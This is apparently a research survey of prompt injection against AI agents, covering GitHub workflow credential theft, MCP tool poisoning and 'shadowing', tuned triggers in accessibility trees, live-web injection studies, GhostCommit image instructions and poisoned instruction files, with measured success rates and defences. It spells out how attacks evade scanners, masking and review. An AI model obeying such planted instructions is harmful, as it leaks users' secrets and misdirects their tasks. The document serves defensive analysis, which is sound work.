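GitHub had three further defences around this agent, and Guan got past each of them:

- GitHub removed credentials from the settings of the agent's command shell. Other processes on the machine still had them, and the shell could read those processes' settings.
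- A scanner checked the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential. The planted instructions had the agent encode the data first, so the scanner didn't recognise it.
- A firewall blocked connections to unapproved sites. It had to allow GitHub itself, which is where the agent sent the file.

None of these defences relied on the model recognising an injection, so they are sounder in principle than a warning in the prompt. They failed because each covered only some of the ways a credential could leak.

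All three vendors confirmed the findings, though SecurityWeek reports that the changes at Anthropic and Google left the agents with much the same tools. Guan gives no success rates. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of the code, so the attack on Claude Code Security Review matters mainly for projects that have overridden this setting. Issues have no such default protection, so agents that read them may be easier targets.

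### Attacks found on public GitHub projects

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines how often people try such attacks. Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. Their data included every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, and a less complete archive going back to August 2025. They extracted HTML comments, used two language models to sort them, and checked the remaining findings by hand.

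Researchers found 2,281 pieces of hidden text directed at agents. Of these, 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one for every 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers run to sort issues, review code or test changes. About one in five named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's workflow.

An issue opened in July 2026 on Google's Gemini CLI project shows how specific these attacks can be. The visible text reports a bug, but a hidden comment addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate issues describes an invented maintenance procedure. In that procedure, the agent encodes its GitHub token and copies it into a variable with an ordinary-looking name. A later step in the workflow might then print the variable, and the encoding would defeat GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

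Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. When the researchers removed HTML comments before the model read the text, none succeeded. Few legitimate requests to an agent depend on text that the maintainer can't see, so removing these comments should cause most projects few problems.

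The count probably underestimates the total number of injection attempts on GitHub, because the search covered only hidden text. It would miss a visible title like the one Khan tested, or a planted commit message or filename. Removing HTML comments wouldn't stop those attacks either. The 19% is hard to compare with Khan's result, because Khan wrote a title for one known prompt, while the replay included attacks by people of varying skill.

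About two thirds of the findings were hidden notes that projects left for their own agents, for example to claim a task or pass it on. Their use grew fivefold in four months. The notes are plain text in public discussions, so anyone who can comment can write a similar one. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. An outsider could copy the format to try to get the project's agent to treat a change as already reviewed. GitHub records which account posted each comment, so a project could use ordinary software to discard notes from outside accounts before the model reads them.

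## How can a tool's description hijack an agent that never calls the tool?

A tool's description can hijack an agent because the model reads all the loaded descriptions when it decides what to do, and any of them can contain a rule about a different tool. For example, a calculator's description might include a rule that all email has to go through a particular address. The agent may then follow this rule whenever it sends email, even if it never uses the calculator. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for planting instructions in a tool's definition. In MCPTox, a benchmark in which the poisoned tool never runs, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. But MCPTox tested models from 2025 and earlier, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the latest ones.

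### What a tool definition contains

When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns a structured record for each one. According to *Poison everywhere*, a post for the security company CyberArk (Kosman, 2025), the record includes the tool's name and description, the parameters the model fills in, their types and default values, and which of them are required. An email tool might have parameters for the recipient, the subject and the body.

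The software then adds these records to the context. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MCP specification doesn't require the software to check the text first. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines eight coding agents and lists tool descriptions as a way to plant instructions in all eight. It classes this as direct injection, along with text that an attacker adds to the system prompt.

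Many agents load every tool definition at the start of a session, whatever the user asks. The model has to compare descriptions to choose a tool, so it also reads the descriptions of tools it doesn't use. The format doesn't limit a description to its own tool, and an honest description may mention another tool, for instance to explain which should run first.

Claude Code at first loads only the names of MCP tools, which should reduce the risk because a description can't affect the model until the agent fetches it. Once the agent fetches a poisoned definition for some task, the protection ends because the text stays in the context.

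### A calculator that redirected email

The first public demonstration was *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, which sells defences for agents. The company ran two experiments with the code editor Cursor.

In the first, the user asked a calculator tool for a sum. The tool's description contained a full page of instructions for the model. They were to read a private login key and a settings file that often holds other passwords, pass their contents to the calculator in an extra parameter, explain the arithmetic at length, and not mention the files. Cursor's approval dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the key, even in the expanded view, so the user approved what looked like a sum.

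In the second experiment, the agent never called the malicious tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with another calculator. The calculator's description claimed that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to the attacker's address, which would forward it. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it sent the message to that address instead.

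Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It is harder to notice than the first attack because the session record shows only the trusted email tool. A user would have to open the details of the call to see the changed recipient.

These experiments showed that the attack was possible, but Invariant Labs gives no success rate or model version. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), published the same month, points out that a malicious server can have the agent send it the whole conversation, and can keep collecting conversations for as long as the user stays connected.

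### Planted text outside the description

Kosman then tested whether other parts of the definition would also work. He changed the software that generates the definitions and tried each version in Cursor.

| Where the planted text was | What happened |
|---|---|
| A parameter's type | Cursor rejected the definition as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the call |
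| An invented extra field | The agent did what the text asked |
| A parameter's name | The agent did what the name implied |

In the last test, the calculator had a clean description, but the name of one parameter implied that it should hold the contents of a private key file. The model filled it in as it would any other parameter. The tool contained no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss this, and a user who saw only the description probably would too.

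Kosman's results show that a scanner or approval dialog has to cover more than the description. His broader conclusion, that every field could hold an injection, has less support because he reports a single outcome for each field and didn't test default values. In both successful tests the agent called the poisoned tool, so they don't show whether these fields can hijack an agent that never calls it. An invented field could probably hold a rule about another tool as easily as a description can, but a parameter name has much less room for one.

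He also worded requests as errors and placed them in a tool's output. In one example, a weather tool with clean code and a clean description passes on the reply from an outside weather service. The service returns normal forecasts during testing and returns a request for a private key only when it detects real use. This is an ordinary injection through a tool result, since the agent has to call the tool for it to work, but a reviewer could check the tool's entire definition and even its code without finding anything.

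### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow a poisoned tool definition. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test, they put the definitions of one server's tools in the system prompt, added one poisoned definition, and gave the model an innocent request. The attack succeeded if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instructions.

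| Kind of attack | Example | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool imitates a common function | The user asks for the time, and the agent reads a private key | 224 | 36.7% |
| A rule adds a step to another task | The user asks for a new file, and the agent first reads a private key | 548 | 26.7% |
| A rule changes what another tool receives | The user sends an email, and it goes to the attacker | 725 | 46.7% |

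(The cases add up to 1,497, although the paper gives a total of 1,348.)

The third kind, the same attack as Invariant Labs' redirected email, worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder for the model to detect because the model still uses the tool the user wanted and only one value is wrong.

The attack's success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the planted text 34.3% of the time and had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack is meant to stay hidden, though in real use the agent would still have run a stranger's tool on the user's behalf.

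Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability is fairly good, since turning it on raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of the four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence for model size is weaker, since the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion version, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion version.

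Marking the planted text as important raised the average success rate by only 2.0 points. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lowered the success rate of the third kind of attack from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because the model's developers had trained it to distrust such markers.

Planted text also needs a trigger, a stated condition for when the model should act. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark for injections in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for text written for MCPTox. A model may act at once on a tool result because it arrives in the middle of a task, but it has little reason to act on an order without a trigger in a description, which sits among many others from the start. A low attack success rate on benchmarks of tool results therefore doesn't show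 that a model is safe from poisoned descriptions.

The MCPTox rates apply to models, not finished products, because Wang and colleagues tested without an approval dialog or other safeguard that could stop a call. They recorded which tool the model chose and the values it passed to that tool.

### Tools that insert themselves into a task

An attacker can also describe a malicious tool as a helper for other tools, without including any false rule. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested tools described as preparing another tool's input or checking its output. In this attack the agent does call the malicious tool, but the user never asked for it.

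One example involves a tool that finds financial news by a company's stock symbol, not its name. The attacker offers a second tool that converts names to symbols. GPT-4o-mini already knew the symbols and could use the news tool without help, but it called the converter when one was available. The converter can then record what the user is researching or return the wrong symbol. In one test, the agent looked up Nike instead of Netflix.

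The researchers automated the attack and ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Their software wrote a malicious helper for each target and tried it five times before the target and five times after. If fewer than three of five attempts worked, the software could rewrite the helper's description and try again.

The agent called the helper at least once in ten attempts for 50 of the 66 tools, or about 75%. The helper obtained data from the task in 48 cases and corrupted the task's input or results in 45. Most of the 50 tools could be exploited much more often than once in ten attempts. In both kits, the median success rate for helpers placed before the target was 100%.

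The 75% still needs careful reading, because an honest helper with the same description would also have counted. Agents are supposed to call useful tools, so the figures for stolen and corrupted data are better measures of harm. The researchers also chose the 66 tools from 281 partly because they were easy to set up and free to use.

Attempts with a helper placed before the target succeeded 75.2% of the time on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% on Llama 4 Scout. The researchers attribute Llama's low rate to its trouble using tools in the right order. The helpers had also already been revised when the researchers tried them on the other two models, which may account for some of the gap.

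Four existing defences made little difference. In tests on ten of the targets, helpers placed before the target succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and 60% to 77% with one of the four in place. One defence scans tool results for planted instructions, but these helpers work without them. Another removes tools that seem irrelevant to the user's request, but the helpers are written to look relevant.

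### Seven products and four attacks

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested poisoned tools in seven finished products in November 2025. It rated an attack "unsafe" if it completed undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if the product prevented it.

| Product and model | Read secret files | Log all tool use | Disguise a link | Run a remote script |
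|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue, Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow, Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor, several models | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

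The file-reading attack nearly repeated Invariant Labs' first experiment, so Cursor was still vulnerable seven months later. In the logging attack, the attacker wrote in the tool's description that it had priority over all other servers' tools. Cursor followed the description and ran the logging tool before the others, which gave the attacker a record of the user's prompts.

Some of the ratings are weak evidence about the products' defences. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from disguised links because they run in a text terminal. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", so it's unclear whether the description alone would have made them run it. Huang and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and don't say how often they repeated each test.

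In their companion paper, Huang and colleagues argue that the product matters more than the model, because the same model behaved differently in different products. Their own list of models undermines this. Only three of the seven products ran Sonnet 4.5 alone, and none of those three was rated "unsafe". Cursor's results could come from its approval dialogs, whichever models it used, or both. A fair test would run the same model in all seven products.

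Most of the effective protection came from the model's refusals. Five of the seven products did not check tool definitions, and the other two checked them only partly. Cline and Claude Desktop showed all of a call's parameters when asking for approval, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long values. An attacker could put stolen data out of view and rely on the user to click "approve".

### Descriptions that change after approval

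A tool's definition can change after a user has read and approved it. The server supplies the definition each time the agent asks, so the server's operator can offer a harmless version for review and replace it afterward. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, says a server can notify the agent's software that its tools have changed and then send new descriptions. The poisoned version affects every later session that uses the server.

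Checking the installed package may not reveal a malicious description. Some LangChain tools load their names and descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, according to *Les Dissonances*. The package can then contain a harmless general description while the model receives different text from the server.

Microsoft warned companies about poisoned tool descriptions on 30 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports that the danger is leaks through tool calls the company has already approved. Microsoft illustrated this with an invented scenario about a finance team's invoice tool. The company in the scenario had approved the tool months earlier and never reviewed it in depth, according to Waxell's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Leak Agent Data* (2026).

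### Pinning, signing and renewed approval

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the agent's software stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved tool definition and compares it with the hash of each definition the server sends later. If the hashes differ, the software can block the tool or ask the user to approve it again. Ten days after its first post, the company released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for both poisoned and changed descriptions.

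Pinning is a good defence against silent changes if the hash covers the whole definition, including parameter names and any extra fields. Pinning only the package's version would miss changes to descriptions that come from a remote server. Even a complete hash doesn't protect against a definition that was malicious when the user approved it, or against text planted in the tool's results, so the weather tool in Kosman's example would pass every check.

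A publisher can also attach a cryptographic signature to a tool's definition, which the agent's software uses to confirm who published the text and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an impostor from passing off a tool as another company's, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen the publisher's key. Huang and colleagues mention a proposal by Bhatt and others that combines authenticated tool definitions with access rules, but there is little evidence yet on how well signing works in practice.

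Both methods eventually depend on a person. Honest developers often update their tools, and each update changes the hash, so users would get many requests to renew their approval and might accept them without reading. Requests would be easier to check if they showed only the changed words, but users might still not recognise a well-written rule as an attack.

Under the MCP specification's revision of 28 July 2026, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, according to the change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A security company that scans a server should therefore see the same list as the server's users, and any difference would be a sign that something is wrong. But a malicious server can break the rule, and an honest one can still change its list over time.

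Annotations are hints a server gives about how its tools behave. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain in a March post that the specification requires agents' software to treat these hints as untrusted by default, though each developer decides how much weight to give them. Developers can't apply the same rule as easily to tool descriptions, because the model relies on them to use the tools.

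### Does installing a tool already mean trusting its maker?

Some developers see tool poisoning as a new form of an old problem. In their view, anyone who installs a stranger's software is already taking a risk, and the tool's description adds little to it. When a user called Bogdanp (2025) shared *Poison everywhere* on the forum Hacker News, the programmer Simon Willison commented that it extended earlier reports about harmful MCP tools and that people need to be careful about what they install.

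The argument is strongest for a server that runs on the user's own computer. Unless the user confines it, such a server can typically read the same files as any other program she runs, so a malicious maker could steal the private key directly, without persuading a model to hand it over.

It is much weaker for remote servers. A remote calculator runs on its maker's machine and can't open the user's files. Its maker normally receives only the numbers the agent sends, a risk the user might reasonably accept from a stranger. But a poisoned description gives the maker access to the user's files through the agent's own file-reading tool, and the user never agreed to that access.

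Trust in the maker also doesn't help when someone else controls the text. Cline's users had good reason to trust its developers, but a third party with a stolen token published version 2.3.0. A server may also pass on text from elsewhere. CyberArk's *Is your AI safe?* describes one that looks harmless but forwards each request to a second, hidden server and relays the response.

The biggest difficulty is that tools can affect one another. With ordinary software, a user can limit the harm from an untrusted calculator by denying it access to her email. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the calculator had no such access, but the agent used the trusted email tool instead. Willison called this interference between servers "a huge issue" in April 2025. A user who connects a tool therefore trusts its maker with everything the agent can do in that session, which is far more trust than most users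 would expect a calculator to require.

A cautious user could open a separate session for an untrusted tool, with no access to email or private files. This would limit the damage, but she would lose the ability to combine tools, which is often why people connect several. IsolateGPT, a research system, tries to preserve that ability by keeping tools apart and asking the user before one receives another's data. *Les Dissonances* tested it with a malicious tool that claimed to add tax and tips to a taxi fare. In all ten runs, IsolateGPT planned to use the malicious tool immediately after the real fare tool. The user would then have to decide whether a tip calculator should see the fare, and would have little reason to refuse.

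## Can image descriptions and other text that people do not see hijack an agent?

Text that people don't see on a web page can hijack an agent that reads the page's underlying structure. In a 2025 experiment, planted strings controlled a small open model in at least 83% of tests on each of five websites, but the researchers had tuned the strings to that model. Instructions collected from live websites, mostly in hidden text, worked in only about 1.6% of tests. These experiments didn't test image descriptions separately from the rest of the page, so there is little evidence about their effect alone.

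### How a browsing agent receives a page

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a text format that mixes the page's words with markup for its structure and appearance. Some agents read the HTML directly, while others receive a screenshot or plain text with the markup removed. Many use the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, links, buttons and text that the browser makes for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. An agent can also combine these forms.

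Screen readers rely especially on alt text and labels. Alt text is a description that a page's author attaches to an image. Labels name the controls on a page, such as a button that shows only a magnifying glass. The table shows what each form typically includes, though products process pages differently.

| What the agent receives | Alt text and unseen labels | Text hidden by styling | Comments in the code |
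|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extracted plain text | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Accessibility tree | Yes | Some | No |
| Screenshot | No | No, unless it is merely faint | No |

The accessibility tree includes some hidden text, depending on how the page hides it. If the page's styling removes an element from display altogether, the browser normally leaves it out of the tree. Text usually stays in the tree if it is transparent, tiny, the same colour as the background or positioned beyond the edge of the screen.

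Researchers have known for some time that all these forms can carry an attack. *EIA* (2024), an early study of attacks that extract private information from web agents, described its methods as applicable to agents that use HTML, screenshots or both. *LoginTrap* (2026) also includes accessibility data and visual elements, such as pop-ups and banners, as routes for attack. On phones, *Not an A11y* (2026) examines injection through Android's accessibility features. A mobile agent reads the screen again before each tap or keystroke, so an attacker may get many chances during one task.

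### A tuned attack through the accessibility tree

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested an agent that combines Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with BrowserGym, an open framework for web agents. At each step, BrowserGym gives the model the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions. The model replies with an action, such as clicking element 142, and BrowserGym carries it out.

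The planted text was not a readable instruction. It was a trigger, a string that a search program had tuned to make the model give one particular reply. The program repeatedly replaces parts of the string and looks for changes that make the desired reply more likely. It tries to find the trigger *t* that minimises

−Σ log p(y | aᵢ, t, bᵢ)

Here *y* is the reply the attacker wants, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the parts of prompt *i* before and after the trigger, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that reply. Johnson and colleagues summed over 25 prompts with different user goals, so that one trigger would work for many requests. The attacker needs a copy of the model to run this search.

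The researchers made a trigger for each of five real websites and tested each trigger with 200 user goals. One trigger made the agent click an advertisement, and another made it refuse to play chess on the grounds that this would be cheating. The advertisement trigger had the lowest success rate, at 83%. Triggers failed more often when the user's request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo.

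In a second experiment, the researchers tried to steal login details with one trigger, which they tuned on eight login pages and tested on 11 others. The agent leaked both the username and password on three of the new pages, and at least one of the two on six. The trigger was in a pop-up that represented a malicious browser extension. This makes the result less worrying, because an extension that can alter a login page can often read the password as the agent types it.

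The triggers failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two other small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Earlier research suggests that tuning a trigger on several models at once can help it work on others, but Johnson and colleagues didn't test this. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows which model the agent uses and can obtain a copy. Many commercial agents run on models whose developers don't release copies.

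### Alt text has little evidence of its own

An attacker could plausibly use alt text for the same purpose. A user looking at a product photo doesn't see its description, while an agent working from the accessibility tree may have no other information about the photo. Anyone who uploads an image to a shop or forum can often write its description too, and HTML doesn't limit the description's length.

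However, Johnson and colleagues didn't compare alt text with other parts of the page. They placed each trigger in a part of the prompt's page text that an attacker might control, such as a comment or an advertisement. Their results show that text in the tree can control the model, but they don't show whether the model is more or less likely to follow an instruction in an image description than one in a paragraph. A fair test would put the same instruction in alt text, a button's label and an ordinary paragraph, and keep everything else constant.

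Instructions planted in alt text also seem to be rare on the live web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, only one of them in an image element. Few people may have tried it, or the study's search terms may have missed the attempts.

### How common hidden instructions are on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand to remove tutorials and news articles about them. Of 1.2 billion pages, 9,676 contained an instruction aimed at AI, or about one in 124,000. These pages were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. The researchers found the rest of their 15,387 instructions through two search engines for internet-connected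 servers.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

Response headers are short fields that a server sends before the page, and browsers don't display them. Most of these instructions were in invented fields with names such as "X-AI". Agents that work from screenshots, plain text or the accessibility tree don't receive these headers, so about half of the instructions would not reach them. Structured data is a machine-readable summary of the page, mainly for search engines.

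Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, on their own sites. Contributors of content such as job advertisements wrote another 18%, and commenters wrote 2%. Many operators were trying to stop AI companies from collecting their content. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and thousands of others were meant to forbid the use of personal or copyrighted material or to make bots identify themselves.

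Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,521 instructions meant to influence what a model would say about a product, business or person, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, though another 157 contained commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

These numbers are a lower bound, especially for skilled attacks. The search looked for phrases such as orders to ignore previous instructions, which helps explain why 99% of the results tried to override the model's task. It would probably have missed a planted paragraph that looked like a routine repair step or an approved exception. In the experiments on logs and tool errors, the attacks that worked often used this kind of text.

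Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI agents stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw few attempts to steal data and described them as unsophisticated. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the number could have been very small to begin with.

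### Visible text and criminal campaigns

Estimates of how much of this text is hidden differ. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the instructions as invisible to people and 236, or 1.5%, as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared from the pages by the time they checked. But in data from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Just under 20% of the prompts were in HTML attributes, which are settings attached to page elements, and 16.9% used styling that stops the browser from displaying the text.

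The two collections differ, and Khodayari and colleagues' includes thousands of headers that are always invisible. Their definition of hidden text is also broad. It covers text whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, which can be faint but still readable, and text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text a person could reach by scrolling. Two of Unit 42's visible examples were in page footers, so counting such text as hidden could explain some of the gap.

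Unit 42 found more openly harmful aims than Google did. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its cases, second only to attempts to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Other pages contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, subscribe to a service or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of pages, and its parent company sells products that block such attacks.

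The most elaborate example was an advertisement for military-style glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer that the advertisement had already passed its checks. The attacker hid copies with tiny type, transparent text and off-screen positioning, and used a script to add the text after the page loaded. A scanner that missed one version could pass it to the model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working advertisement checker.

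Criminals have also tried to attract agents to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both groups first pushed their sites up the search results, then used styling to hide instructions from human visitors. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found ten live injections whose aims included fraud and the theft of access keys. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages.

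### Plain text made models more likely to comply

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had collected on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 trials. The snapshot in the table is a structured description of the displayed page, similar to an accessibility tree. The raw response includes the headers as well as the HTML.

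| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps the model recognise hidden text. The HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or an element with no height. A program that strips the markup may keep the sentence, which then looks like part of the article.

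Many trials with HTML and raw responses failed because the pages were too long for some models, but these failures don't explain the difference in compliance. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. A stronger objection is that the formats may not have delivered the same instructions. For example, plain text wouldn't include an instruction from a header. If the sample contained many such instructions, 3.9% understates how often models obeyed the text they received.

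Small models were the most vulnerable. They followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The closed commercial models identified an injection in a quarter of their trials. In six cases across the study, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

These rates are much lower than those of Johnson and colleagues, mainly because most of the live instructions were crude and they hadn't been tuned to a particular model. The task was also only to write a summary, so the trials don't show how often an agent would buy something or reveal a password.

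### GhostCommit and instructions inside images

An image can carry an instruction in the picture itself. The academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated this on coding agents with an attack called GhostCommit. Malwarebytes' *ghostcommit attack hides malicious ai instructions in images* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The attacker puts written instructions in an image and submits it to a project as part of a pull request.
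2. The pull request also includes an AGENTS.md file that points to the image.
3. A reviewer reads the code but doesn't open the image, and the project accepts the change.
4. During a later task, a coding agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions.

The attack was meant to steal secrets from the project. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, lists the group's own account, *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* NSFOCUS attributes the weakness to a review process that still checks only text, even though the agent can read images.

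GhostCommit depends heavily on the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, so it doesn't show that an agent would obey an image it came across by chance. The reference to the image is also in plain text, so a careful reviewer could notice it and ask why an agent needs to read a picture. Like GhostCommit, Tenable's filename attack kept the full instructions separate from the text that pointed to them. A project could have its review software open every image that an instruction file mentions, or reject such references.

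Image files can also contain metadata, such as the photographer's name, a caption or the camera model, which is separate from the alt text in a web page. When an agent sends a picture to a model that can interpret images, the model normally receives only the picture. The metadata reaches the context if the agent runs a program that prints it, or if the software extracts it automatically, as a photo-cataloguing tool might. An attacker who can supply the file can usually edit these fields. The surveys of web pages covered the text of pages and server responses, not the metadata of photographs, so they don't measure this channel.

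SVG images are an exception because they consist of text that describes shapes. An agent that opens one as a file reads this text, including parts that never appear in the drawing. The advertisement that Unit 42 found had instructions in one of these parts. A company that scans only web pages and documents could miss such instructions.

### The cost of showing agents only what people see

One remedy is for software to remove anything invisible to people before the model reads the page. This would eliminate most of the instructions now on the web, by Khodayari and colleagues' count. It would also remove hidden GitHub comments, which most agents receive, as Nakibly and Babo note. But the software has to work out what the browser would display and delete the rest. Stripping the markup isn't enough, because it can leave hidden sentences in place and make them look ordinary.

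A screenshot avoids most of this work, but it can also contain hidden text. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison discusses a finding by the browser company Brave that Comet and other AI browsers could pick up instructions that people can't see in a screenshot. A model may distinguish shades that look identical to a person. Screenshots also don't remove visible injections, such as text in a footer that few people read.

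Discarding alt text to prevent hijacking would deprive blind people of information that page authors wrote for them. A blind person may ask an agent to describe a page she can't see, and the alt text may identify a person or explain a chart better than the model can from the picture.

Filtering by appearance can't easily separate legitimate hidden text from an attack. Web developers often position text off-screen so that screen readers will announce it without changing the page's design. The military-glasses advertisement used the same technique. A filter that deleted all off-screen text would also remove helpful labels from honest sites.

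Agents also use the page's structure to act. BrowserGym's agent clicks a button by giving its number in the accessibility tree. If the button shows only an icon, its label may be the only text that explains what it does. An agent that uses screenshots has to recognise the icon and work out where to click. Agents may also need hidden parts of a page, such as a menu that appears only after a click.

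A developer could keep the labels but limit their length, since a button rarely needs more than a few words. This would block long instructions and perhaps many tuned triggers. A limit would be harder to apply to alt text, because a useful description of a chart can take several sentences. Even a strict limit would leave room for a pointer to instructions elsewhere, since Tenable sent an agent to a second file with text no longer than a filename.

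## Which channels do developers and products treat as trusted?

Coding agents trust instruction files more than almost anything else in a project, even when the files come from a stranger's unmerged pull request. Several also put filenames or Git data in trusted parts of the prompt. Agents trust error reports and log entries less because they arrive as tool output, but often act on them anyway. When researchers reported attacks through these channels, some vendors changed their products. Others replied that the behaviour was intended, or that preventing the attack was someone else's job.

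### Instruction files in code editors

Claude Code looks for an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. These files contain instructions, such as which command to use for running the tests, and they are useful because agents obey them. *GitInject* argues that a vendor couldn't stop its agent from trusting these files without also removing the feature.

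Two 2025 attacks on code editors exploited this trust. In the Rules File Backdoor, which Karliner described on Pillar Security's website, an attacker plants instructions in the rule files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot read as project policy. Invisible characters and characters that change text direction help hide the instructions from human reviewers.

AIShellJack, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, tested the same channel systematically. They planted 314 instructions, covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, in rule files from a public collection. *GitInject* reports that the malicious commands succeeded 84% of the time against Copilot and Cursor. Shah gives the figure as "up to 84%", so it is probably the highest rate rather than the average.

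In both attacks, the developer had already added the file to the project and was present while the agent worked. Neither attack shows what happens when the file is part of a change that nobody has accepted.

### The same request as text and as a file

*GitInject* tested that case on real GitHub workflows. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the AI Sequrity Company, wrote software that goes through these steps:

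1. It creates a temporary repository with a workflow in which an agent reviews each pull request.
2. It opens a pull request as an outside contributor. The planted instruction is either in the request's description or in a new instruction file.
3. GitHub's checkout step copies the project, including the proposed changes, to the machine that runs the agent.
4. The agent's software loads the instruction file as guidance from the project's owner, and the agent then starts its review.
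5. The software checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

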